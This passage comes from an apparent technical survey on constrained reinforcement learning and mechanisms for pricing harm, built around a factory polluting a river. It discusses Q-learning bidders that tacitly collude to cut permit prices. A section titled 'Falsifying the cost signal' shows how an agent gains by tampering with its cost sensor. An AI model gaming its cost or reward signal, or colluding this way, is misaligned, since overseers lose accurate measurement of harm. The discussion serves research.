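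1. For about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ episodes, the mechanism explores. It ignores the agents' rewards when choosing actions and instead gives itself a bonus for reaching situations it knows little about. It records everyone's rewards along the way.
2. From the data, it works out the policy that seems best for the whole group.
3. For each agent, it estimates what the others would get under the policy that is best for them alone, and what they will get under the policy from step 2. The difference is the agent's charge.
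4. It runs the policy from step 2 for an episode, collects the charges and goes back to step 2. It may add the new data to the old.

The regret for total welfare, for each agent and for the mechanism grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate for all three. As with VCG-Learn, honest reporting is only asymptotically optimal. The proof also requires the transition probabilities and rewards to be linear functions of features that the designer supplies in advance, but a universal agent has to learn without them.

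Ng and colleagues point out that a mechanism that does the learning itself can use everyone's data, while a single agent usually sees only its own. The disadvantage is that all the agents seem to need the same time horizon. They suggest replacing the linear functions with approximations of AIXI to handle more general worlds, but give no regret bound for that case.

The assumption that the world returns to its starting state rules out lasting damage. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops this assumption and studies a market that never restarts. Dishonest agents have more power in this setting, because a false report can steer the market into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the algorithm detects the problem and recovers. The paper's algorithm changes its policy less and less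 often, and after each change it waits for the market to settle before measuring anything. With high probability, its average regret falls to a level that the designer can make as small as desired, and the mechanism it learns is approximately truthful and efficient.

But Leon and Etesami replace the restarts with the assumption that, whatever the mechanism does, every state can be reached from every other state in a single step with at least some fixed probability $\alpha$. Such a world has no traps. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, a river without any fish would have a healthy stock again within 100 steps on average, even if the factory kept running dirty. Both results therefore show that a mechanism can learn the right charge through experience if its mistakes are reversible, but neither covers the case in which the fish die out permanently.

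### Two refineries that learn to bid

In the mechanisms so far, agents only reported their rewards and the mechanism did the learning. Ng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the bidders themselves learn. Two oil refineries make a profit of $0.20 on each litre of fuel before any payment for pollution, and each can produce up to 100 million litres a day. If refinery $i$ produces $y$ million litres, it emits

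$$s_i(y)=i\left(\frac{y^3}{5}-12y^2+200y+888\right)$$

tons of greenhouse gases per day. The second refinery therefore emits twice as much as the first for the same output. Ng and colleagues put the damage at $190 per ton.

If pollution is free, both refineries run at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons a day between them. If they have to pay $190 per ton, the first cuts its output to 62.7 million litres and the second to 50.7 million. Together they then emit about 28,000 tons. (The paper gives 28,682, but its own formula comes to about 28,040.)

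The third arrangement is a cap. Each day the mechanism sells 15,000 permits, each for one ton of emissions, in five lots of 3,000. The higher bidder wins the lot and pays the other's bid, which is the VCG charge for this kind of auction. As a baseline, Ng and colleagues let each refinery bid exactly the extra profit that the next lot would bring. The first refinery can make 42 million litres with its first 3,000 permits, so it bids $8.4 million, beats the second refinery's bid of $6.1 million, and pays $6.1 million. Another 3,000 permits would let it make only 8 million more litres, so it bids $1.6 million for the next lot and loses. By the end of the day, it has 9,000 permits and the other has 6,000.

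Ng and colleagues then replaced these simple bidders with agents that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action in every state and corrects the estimates after each try. The state was the number of permits each refinery held, and the actions were 170 possible bids of up to $8.4 million. The three learning experiments differed only in the reward, which was each refinery's own profit, the joint profit of both, or its own profit minus the other's.

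| Arrangement | Tons per day | Price per ton | First refinery's profit | Second refinery's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 302,664 | 0 | $20m | $20m |
| Fixed price | about 28,000 | $190 | $9.58m | $7.77m |
| Cap, simple bids | 15,000 | about $747 | $3.1m | $5.3m |
| Cap, own profit | 15,000 | about $100 | about $9m | about $9m |
| Cap, joint profit | 15,000 | 0 | $11.04m | $8.45m |
| Cap, own minus other's profit | 15,000 | about $550 | $1.6m in one run | 0 in that run |

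With the joint reward, the refineries drove the price to zero without communicating. Each could see only how many permits both of them held. Since the winner pays the loser's bid, a refinery that bids nothing lets the other win that lot for free, and they learned to take turns doing this. They ended up with 9,000 and 6,000 permits, as under the simple bids, so they made the same amount of fuel and caused the same pollution. The only difference was that they kept the $11.2 million the simple bidders had paid for permits.

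It is unsurprising that bidders rewarded for their joint profit learn to avoid paying. The result for refineries rewarded only for their own profit is more worrying, because they had no stake in each other's success and still pushed the permit price from about $747 down to about $100. Some of this drop may just reflect foresight, since the simple bidders never considered that permits might be cheaper later in the day. Either way, the price fell well below the damage of $190 per ton.

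When each refinery also wanted the other to do badly, the price stayed high but the result was wasteful. In one run, the first refinery won all five lots and made 62 million litres, while the joint-profit bidders made 97 million with the same number of permits. The first refinery paid $1.9 million for a lot worth $1.0 million to it, because losing the lot to its rival would have counted as an even bigger loss.

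None of this affected total emissions, because the mechanism issued only 15,000 permits. With no cap and a price of zero, the refineries would have emitted 302,664 tons. The cap protected the people harmed by the pollution even when the price was far too low, as long as someone could stop refineries from emitting without a permit.

Someone also had to choose the number 15,000. If the damage really is $190 per ton, the fixed price produces a benefit of about $17.35 million a day after subtracting the damage. The cap produces at most about $16.64 million, because it prevents some production worth more than the harm it does. A regulator who doubts the $190 figure might still prefer the cap, since the loss from setting it too tight here is only about $0.7 million a day.

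### A mechanism that resists collusion

The joint-profit refineries gained at the expense of the permit seller. The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism is designed to prevent such gains. When an agent's report or latest observation changes another agent's expected payoff, one immediately pays the other the difference. If news from the factory lowers the fishers' expected payoff by 0.2, the factory pays them 0.2, and if the news raises it by the same amount, they pay the factory. The fishers' expected total, including payments, therefore stays the same whatever the factory reports.

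Let $C_i$ be the expected utility guaranteed to a truthful agent $i$, and let $M$ be the highest total that the whole group can expect. The mechanism is built so that the guarantees add up to $M$. If the members of a coalition $K$ lie together, the truthful agents outside it still get their guaranteed amounts, so the coalition can expect at most

$$M-\sum_{i\notin K}C_i=\sum_{i\in K}C_i.$$

In an example from *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, three agents can expect a total of 9, and each is guaranteed 3 if it tells the truth. No pair can therefore expect more than 6, which its two members would also get by telling the truth. Under another payment rule, two agents who coordinate their lies raise their combined utility from 1 to 6 or from 3 to 4, depending on what the third reports.

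This would also stop the two machines from the previous section, which made a harmful action go ahead by inflating their claims and paid nothing for it. Under the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, they would have to compensate the three people they harmed. But the mechanism protects only agents that take part, and the refinery auction did not include anyone who suffers from the emissions.

The mechanism also needs much more information than the VCG protocol, which leaves agents to estimate their own valuations. To calculate how much a report has changed someone's prospects, the mechanism needs its own estimate of every agent's valuation. Ng and colleagues prove the guarantee for a mechanism with knowledge of the environment, and say that a mechanism without it would have to estimate the valuations from data. If those estimates are wrong, the mechanism guarantees the wrong amounts. A mechanism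 that could estimate everyone's valuations well would also have less need for agents to report them.

*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) reduces the knowledge required. The original mechanism, by Csóka, Liu, Rodivilov and Teytelboym, requires advance knowledge of how likely the agents are to have various preferences and prospects. In the new version, the agents report their starting situations and the mechanism then runs for the world they describe, but they get lower guarantees. For repeated allocation of a single good, the paper achieves at least 87.2 per cent of the highest possible total utility without this prior knowledge.

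### Paying the polluter to stop

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* considers a case where the harmed party, called the principal, can't operate the factory's valve and has to influence the factory with money. At each step of an episodic MDP, the principal offers a payment $\tau(a)$ for each action $a$, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent gets its own reward plus the payment, and the principal gets its own reward minus the payment. The payment cancels out of their total welfare, so it affects that total only by changing what the agent does.

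The principal first has to find out how much it takes to change the agent's mind. The smallest payment that makes action $a$ attractive in state $s$ is

$$\tau_s^*(a)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected total reward if it takes action $a$ now and acts in its own best interest afterwards. The principal finds this number by repeated halving. For example, the fishers might offer the factory 0.5 for clean production, which it accepts, then 0.25, which it refuses, then 0.375, which it accepts, and so on until they are close to 0.3. Once the principal knows the price of each action, it uses an ordinary learning algorithm to work out which actions are worth paying for.

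Theorem 1 in the paper states that the welfare regret of this method over $T$ episodes grows more slowly than $T$, so average welfare approaches the best possible. This requires two main conditions. First, every state must keep coming up often enough while the principal explores, which again rules out traps. Second, the agent must be a competent learner. With high probability, its own regret over $T$ episodes must stay below a constant times $T^{\kappa}$, for some $\kappa$ below 1, whatever payments the principal offers. The second condition limits how long the factory can hold out for more money, because each time it refuses 0.4 for clean production to seem more expensive, it loses 0.1, which counts towards its regret.

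As printed, however, the second condition compares the agent with a policy that is optimal for the agent's own reward, without the payments. A factory that always ran dirty, whatever payment it was offered, would then have no regret. The theorem therefore needs a comparison policy that takes the payments into account.

The paper also simulates a Q-learning agent that can take a fast, polluting route to its goal, a slower one with moderate emissions, or a detour that removes pollution. Without payments, the agent mostly took the fast route. When it received a fixed subsidy for the detour, it went that way more often, pollution fell and total welfare rose. But the experimenter set the subsidy in advance to match the agent's cost, so the simulation did not test whether a principal could discover the right payment.

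A charge only makes agents poorer if they do not respond to it. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated groups of agents that followed fixed scripts and made them bear a growing share of the expected harm from their interactions. Total welfare fell from +262 to −67, while the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful stayed the same. They attribute the fall in welfare to the agents' inability to adapt. They also report that the same kind of charge reduced harm and increased welfare in related experiments that combined it with adaptive mechanisms.

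## Charges, budgets and lifetime limits

The cap on the two refineries held emissions at 15,000 tons a day even when permits cost nothing. But a designer who wants a cap still has to decide what to cap: the harm an agent does on average, the harm it can be expected to do, or the harm it actually does. Let $\lambda$ be a charge per unit of cost, $b$ a budget, $L$ a limit on total cost and $\delta$ a small probability. The main options are:

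| Constraint | Exact requirement |
|---|---|
| Charge | maximise $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}(r_t-\lambda c_t)\big]$ |
| Discounted budget | $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}c_t\big]\le b$ |
| Average budget | $\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\big]\le b$ |
| Lifetime limit with a tolerance | $P\big(\sum_{t}c_t>L\big)\le\delta$ |
| Strict lifetime limit | $P\big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\le L\text{ for every }T\big)=1$ |

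McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a lifetime limit an anytime constraint. Their example is a car's fuel tank, since a car "cannot run on expected or future gas".

The same behaviour can score very differently under these requirements. With $\gamma=0.99$, a factory could cause no cost for 120 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step forever. Its discounted cost would be just under 0.3, because the first 120 steps carry 70 per cent of the weight, but its long-run average cost would be 1.

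Suppose a new process has a 1 per cent chance of a leak with a total cost of 100, and does no other harm. Its expected total cost is 1. A lifetime limit of 50 that may be exceeded with a probability of up to 1 per cent allows the process, and would even if the leak's cost were 10,000. A strict limit of 50, which may never be exceeded, forbids it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers a compromise that limits conditional value at risk, the average cost over a set percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. Here, the average over the worst 1 per cent is 100.

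### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually study budgets in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has one or more costs alongside the reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest value among those that stay within the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains the theory, drawing on a textbook by Eitan Altman.

The trick is to choose how often the agent does each thing, and work out the policy afterwards. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Value and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve routinely:

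$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b,$$

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s.$$

The second line keeps the shares physically possible by requiring the time spent in a state to come from starting there, with probability $\beta(s)$, or from arriving there from another state. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives a similar program for average budgets, in which $\rho$ is the long-run share of time.

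In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best wherever the agent starts. With a budget, the best policy can depend on the starting probabilities. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the agent can gain reward by causing harm in one state and earns credit towards the constraint in the other. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it is allowed to cause harm every time. If it has an 80 per cent chance of starting in the state where it can cause harm, it must refrain three-quarters of the time. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, calculate how much a change in the starting probabilities can alter the best achievable value.

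An expected budget therefore lets an agent offset harm in one possible situation with good behaviour in another. An agent unsure whether its river is fragile or sturdy could do the same across those two possibilities. If the river were fragile, the people on it would get no benefit from the harm the agent would have avoided on a sturdy one.

### A budget of 0.3 that no fixed charge can meet

A simple example is a world with one state and two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action gives 0 for both. Average cost may be at most 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action a fraction $x$ of the time, its average reward and average cost are both $x$, so the linear program is to maximise $x$ subject to $x\le0.3$. The best policy takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time.

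Now replace the budget with a charge.

| Charge per unit of cost | Net reward of a risky step | What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | always takes the risk | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | is indifferent | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | never takes the risk | 0 |

No charge makes the agent prefer 30 per cent. The standard method for solving constrained problems nevertheless begins with a charge, called a Lagrange multiplier. It adds the budget to the objective:

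$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda)=x-\lambda(x-0.3)=(1-\lambda)x+0.3\lambda.$$

For a given $\lambda$, the most the agent can get is $1-0.7\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and $0.3\lambda$ if it is above 1. The lowest of these maxima is 0.3, at $\lambda=1$. This equals the best reward under the budget, so there is no duality gap. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) proved a result of this kind for worlds with countably many states. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.31 would bring 0.01 more reward.

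The method finds the right price and reward but not the right behaviour, because at a price of 1 every policy looks equally good. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but an opponent could exploit any strategy except random play.

The problem also arises in worlds with more than one state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in the region between them. With most fixed weights on the regions, the agent either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in the middle. With equal weights, it has no preference about where it spends its time.

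A charge can work when harm rises faster than output. This was true of the refineries, which cut production to the point where an extra litre would have cost more in pollution charges than it earned. In the 0.3 example, reward and cost rise in proportion, so the agent has no reason to stop partway.

### A charge that moves

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the charge but adjust it as costs come in. In the 0.3 example, their rule becomes

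$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(c_t-0.3)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\eta=0.1$, a risky step raises the charge by 0.07 and a safe step lowers it by 0.03. The agent takes the risk when the charge is below 1 and plays safe when it is above 1. The rises and falls balance only if 30 per cent of the steps are risky.

The agent keeps switching between two policies that are each wrong but right on average, and it never settles on the best one. The charge is its memory of how far spending has run ahead of the budget. The paper proves that, with probability one, the long-run average meets the constraint, and that the average reward falls short of the best by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the budget. Here $B$ is 0.7, so the shortfall is at most about 0.025. In the paper's test on a task with four regions that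 required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

The guarantee does little to limit early costs. Starting from a charge of zero, the agent takes the risk 15 times in a row and causes a cost of 15, when the budget would have allowed 4.5. The excess stays below about 11 from then on, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero. A smaller $\eta$ tightens the guarantee on reward but lengthens the initial run of risks, to about 143 steps at $\eta=0.01$. If the fish stock cannot survive 15 dirty steps in a row, it will be lost even though the long-run average meets the budget.

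### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The 0.3 example challenges this hypothesis. A budget ranks policies higher as $x$ rises to 0.3, but ranks every policy with a larger $x$ below all the permitted ones. If each action has a fixed reward, a policy's value is linear in $x$, so it cannot rise and then fall.

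Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this in general for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Such a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, so it cannot reproduce the ranking "maximise one objective, provided another reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. They acknowledge that the result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only needs a particular non-randomising policy to rank first, some reward will always achieve that. They require the full ranking because real learning algorithms rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly.

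Sometimes a single Markov reward cannot even make all the acceptable policies, and only those, optimal. Suppose a factory has a day shift and a night shift, and the designer will accept dirty production on exactly one of them, no matter which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, clean and dirty production must be equally good on each shift, so running dirty on both shifts is also optimal. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses an example with this structure from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) as a case that no single Markov reward can capture.

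Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the trouble to the axioms behind expected utility. One of them, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when each has the same chance of being replaced by a third option, C. Let A and C both be "always safe" and let B be "always risky". The budget forbids B, so A is preferred. Now suppose each is replaced by C 70 per cent of the time. The first mixture is still always safe and earns 0. The second takes the risk 30 per cent of the time, which the budget allows, and earns 0.3, so the preference reverses.

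A budget is useful when nobody trusts an estimate of what the harm is worth, as the refinery cap showed. A defender of single rewards could still call it a flaw that a budget ranks a policy with an average cost of 0.301 below one that earns nothing. If we knew what the harm was worth, a charge equal to that amount would avoid such sudden drops in ranking.

A designer who cares about behaviour can also get around the impossibility results by letting the reward depend on the history. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a risky step if the total cost so far, including that step, is at most 0.3 times the number of steps, and −1 otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward takes the risk whenever the limit allows, which is 30 per cent of the time. Universal agents can handle such a reward without modification, because their environments already use the whole history.

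### Remembering what has been spent

Taking a risky step with 30 per cent probability satisfies the average budget, but it does not limit the number of risky steps in any particular week. Over ten steps, there is about a 35 per cent chance of more than three risky ones, so an agent that must never exceed three has to keep count of those it has taken.

A two-step example shows why. Suppose a factory's start-up has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the factory does. At the second step, the factory can run dirty, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or clean, for no reward and no cost. Total cost must never exceed 1.

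- A factory that remembers the start-up cost runs dirty only if that cost was 0. It earns 0.5 on average and never breaks the limit.
- A factory that forgets must choose in the same way in both cases. If it runs dirty with any probability $p$ above zero, it breaks the limit with probability $p/2$. It therefore has to run clean and earn nothing.

Multiplying the reward by a thousand makes the loss from having no memory a thousand times larger. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without a record of past costs can be arbitrarily bad even with one state, two actions and two steps. If the budget of 1 applied to the expected total cost instead, the policy would need no memory. The factory without memory could then run dirty half the time and earn 0.5, but its total cost would be 2 in a quarter of cases.

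With a budget on expected cost, the best policy may need to randomise but can ignore its past. A policy under a strict lifetime limit needs to know the cost it has already incurred, but McMahan and Zhu show that it never has to randomise, since a suitable deterministic policy always does at least as well. A small change to a strict limit can also have a large effect. In the two-step example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.99 would rule out dirty production altogether, and the start-up alone might exceed it.

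The agent does not have to remember every past cost. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, add one number to the state, the amount of damage the agent may still do, and show that this is enough. They also define the smallest remaining allowance that makes an action safe:

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers every state $s'$ that could follow, and $d$ is 1 if that move could do a unit of damage and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dirty step does one unit of damage and might crack the filter, and a cracked filter leaks one more unit whatever the factory does next. Dirty production then needs an allowance of 2. A factory with 1 left could cover the dirty step but not the leak that might follow. The requirement is the same whether the chance of a crack is one in a million or one in two, so a learner has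 to allow for any outcome it cannot rule out.

AIXI can keep track of a lifetime limit because its history already contains every past cost, but it also needs a reason to stay under the limit. One option is to give it a reward of minus infinity once its total cost passes the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this, but itself uses a bounded penalty for average budgets so that it can prove regret bounds. An infinite penalty also gives no guidance when every available action has some chance of breaking the limit, because every action then has an expected reward of minus infinity.

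Another option is to shut the agent down when it exceeds its budget. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies a hard budget for each episode. McMahan and Zhu object that although exceeding the budget ends the episode, the agent keeps the reward it has already collected. A factory therefore loses nothing by exceeding the budget on the last step of an episode.

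### When nobody can list the harms

All these constraints need a cost $c_t$, and so far a regulator or the fishers have supplied it. Everitt and colleagues found that several of the research agendas they surveyed list negative side effects as a problem. One response is to compute a cost from the agent's effect on what remains possible, without specifying which effects are bad.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the actual state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, the state the world would be in without the agent's interference:

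$$d(s_t,s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\{0,\;R(s'_t,s)-R(s_t,s)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(x,y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Suppose the river's fish stock can be healthy, depleted or extinct. From healthy, the agent can reach all three states, but from extinct it can reach only extinct. If the agent wipes out the fish, it loses access to two of the three states, so the penalty is 2/3. If it depletes a stock that will recover, the penalty is 0. A version of $R$ that discounts for time also penalises damage that takes a long time to undo.

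Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a collection of $n$ auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could expect to earn under the $i$-th one after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The auxiliary rewards need not describe anything people want. If one of them depends on the fish, killing the fish changes how much of that reward the agent could obtain. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change, it also applies to gains, so an agent that seizes a second factory is penalised for its new abilities.

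The agent's incentives depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent again has a reason to stop the spring flood. If it is the world in which the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In Krakovna's example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. It can then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

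Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Turner's formula does, removes this incentive, because once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But this comparison can also fail to penalise a harm the agent has already set in motion. If the factory opens a valve that will slowly fill the river with waste, the baseline at the next step already includes the open valve. Closing it then earns no credit, and under Turner's formula may incur a penalty. Looking further ahead when the agent opens the valve would detect the danger, but would also penalise an agent that planned to close it again.

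In another counterexample, from Stuart Armstrong, an agent builds a second agent that does the harmful work while leaving the first agent's own options unchanged. The penalty can stay near zero because it measures only what the first agent could do. One reply is to also measure what other people and machines could still achieve, but someone then has to specify who those people and machines are and what they might want.

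Even a measure without these loopholes would not measure externalities. Factory noise that keeps a village awake stops when the factory closes, so it leaves every state reachable and goes unpenalized. Wiping out a disease makes some states permanently unreachable, so it would be penalized, though few people would object to it. These penalties are better suited to identifying traps, such as the extinction of the fish, than to setting a fair charge for harm. They also require knowing which states can be reached from which others, and an agent new to the river has to guess this. Skalse and Abate add that instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", typically cannot be written as an ordinary reward.

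### Falsifying the cost signal

The agent receives $c_t$ as a number from its surroundings, and its actions may change that number without changing the harm. A factory might move the fish counter upstream of its discharge pipe or restock the river just above the counter.

By tampering with its sensor, the agent recovers the reward it was losing to the constraint. With a charge of 0.1 per dirty step, the factory earns 0.7 per step with a working sensor and 0.8 with a broken one, so tampering gains it 0.1 per step. If it has used up a lifetime limit and must run clean at 0.5, a sensor stuck at zero lets it run dirty and earn 0.8. That is a gain of 0.3 per step, or a discounted total of 30 with $\gamma=0.99$. A stricter constraint therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to falsify the signal.

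Better learning makes this worse, because an agent that understands the river well also understands which actions would keep the reading low. The mixture may contain one environment in which $c_t$ tracks the fish and another in which it tracks the counter. The two make the same predictions until someone interferes with the counter, and the convergence theorem only guarantees accurate predictions of $c_t$ itself. Everitt and colleagues list reward corruption, the equivalent problem for rewards, as part of the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. They also mention work by Ring and Orseau, who argued that a reward-maximising agent able to modify its own observations would choose to feed itself a false signal of perfect success.

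The VCG charge has a similar weakness, since an agent could avoid paying for the fish it kills by persuading the fishers that the fish are worthless.

A designer can make tampering harder by putting the sensor out of the agent's reach or using several independent sensors. The factory will still tamper if doing so loses it less than the 30 it stands to gain. The designer could also count interference with the sensor as a cost, but would then have to list the possible forms of interference, which side-effect penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

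## Learning to respect a limit in restricted classes of worlds

Even if the cost signal is accurate and cannot be tampered with, an agent new to the river still has to learn which actions cause harm, and it may cause that harm while learning.

### Two worlds that look the same

Hutter's example of a trap, with two worlds and two actions, also yields a lower bound on the risk. Suppose the agent must open one of the factory's two unmarked valves. In the first world, the left valve releases a poison that kills all the river's fish; in the second, the right valve does. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart beforehand, so it opens the left valve with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore kills the fish with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the probability is at least one half.

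The argument covers every possible way of choosing, so a cleverer algorithm does not help. If the agent faces ten such pairs of valves in a row, there are 1,024 possible worlds, and in at least one of them the fish survive with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Prior beliefs only change which worlds carry the risk. An agent with a prior weight of 0.9 on the first world will open the right valve. By its own estimate it has a 10 per cent chance of killing the fish, but in the second world it is certain to kill them.

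Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret if there may be traps. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of worlds explore at random at some stage, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They point out that some guarantees avoid it by measuring regret only from the state the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

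The factory could keep both valves closed, but that helps only if the agent knows that doing nothing is safe, and someone has to supply that knowledge. Researchers who prove guarantees therefore add an assumption, such as a policy already known to be safe, a mentor, or a world that undoes the damage.

### Restarts and a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study a finite CMDP that restarts after every episode of $H$ steps. The expected cost of each episode must stay within a budget $b$. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. It does have one policy, $\pi_0$, and knows that this policy's expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below $b$. Before each episode, it does the following:

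1. It uses all earlier episodes to estimate the reward, the cost and the next state for each action in each state. After $N$ tries of an action, the remaining uncertainty is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.
2. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated cost, so that rarely tried actions look more harmful than they probably are.
3. It adds a larger multiple to the estimated reward, so that the same actions also look more rewarding.
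4. It runs $\pi_0$ until even the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $b$. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Pessimism about cost keeps the agent within the budget, while optimism about reward gives it a reason to try what it knows little about. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every one of $K$ episodes. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is at most of order

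$$\frac{H^3}{b-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that stops mattering as $K$ grows. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

The safety margin $b-c_0$ is in the denominator because it determines how much the agent can experiment. Suppose a hatchery restocks the river every spring, so that each year is a new episode. The limit on expected harm is 0.3 per year, and the engineer's usual schedule causes 0.1. A new schedule might cause as much as 1. If the agent tries the new schedule with probability $x$ and otherwise uses the usual one, the expected harm could be as high as $0.1(1-x)+x$, which stays within the limit if $x$ is at most 22 per cent. If the usual schedule caused 0.29, the agent could try the new one only 1.4 per cent of the time and would learn about it roughly 16 times more slowly.

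As with any budget on expected harm, the actual harm can be much higher. In a year when the agent tries the new schedule, the harm may be more than three times the budget.

If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but doesn't know which one it is, Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violation. Their second algorithm combines a moving charge, like that of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, with a budget tightened by an allowance that shrinks over time. This keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes follow. That constant can be very large. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a margin of 1, the formula allows for an initial period of about 20 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. The total is also net, so a year below the budget cancels a year above it, even though restraint in later years does nothing for the fishers who went hungry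 in the first ones.

### The price of a small margin

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later lowered the regret bound for zero violation to order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(b-c_0)$. The margin $b-c_0$ depends on the safe policy the agent starts with, which may be a poor one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the agent can do better by first looking for a safer policy. During this search, it mixes its experiments with the original policy to stay within the budget. It then uses the safer policy as its new fallback.

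Let $d$ be the margin of the original policy and $\rho$ the largest margin that any policy has. Leaving out the size of the world and logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

With a million episodes, $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, this comes to 11,000, whereas $\sqrt K/d$ would be 100,000. The result holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the distribution of the costs stays the same.

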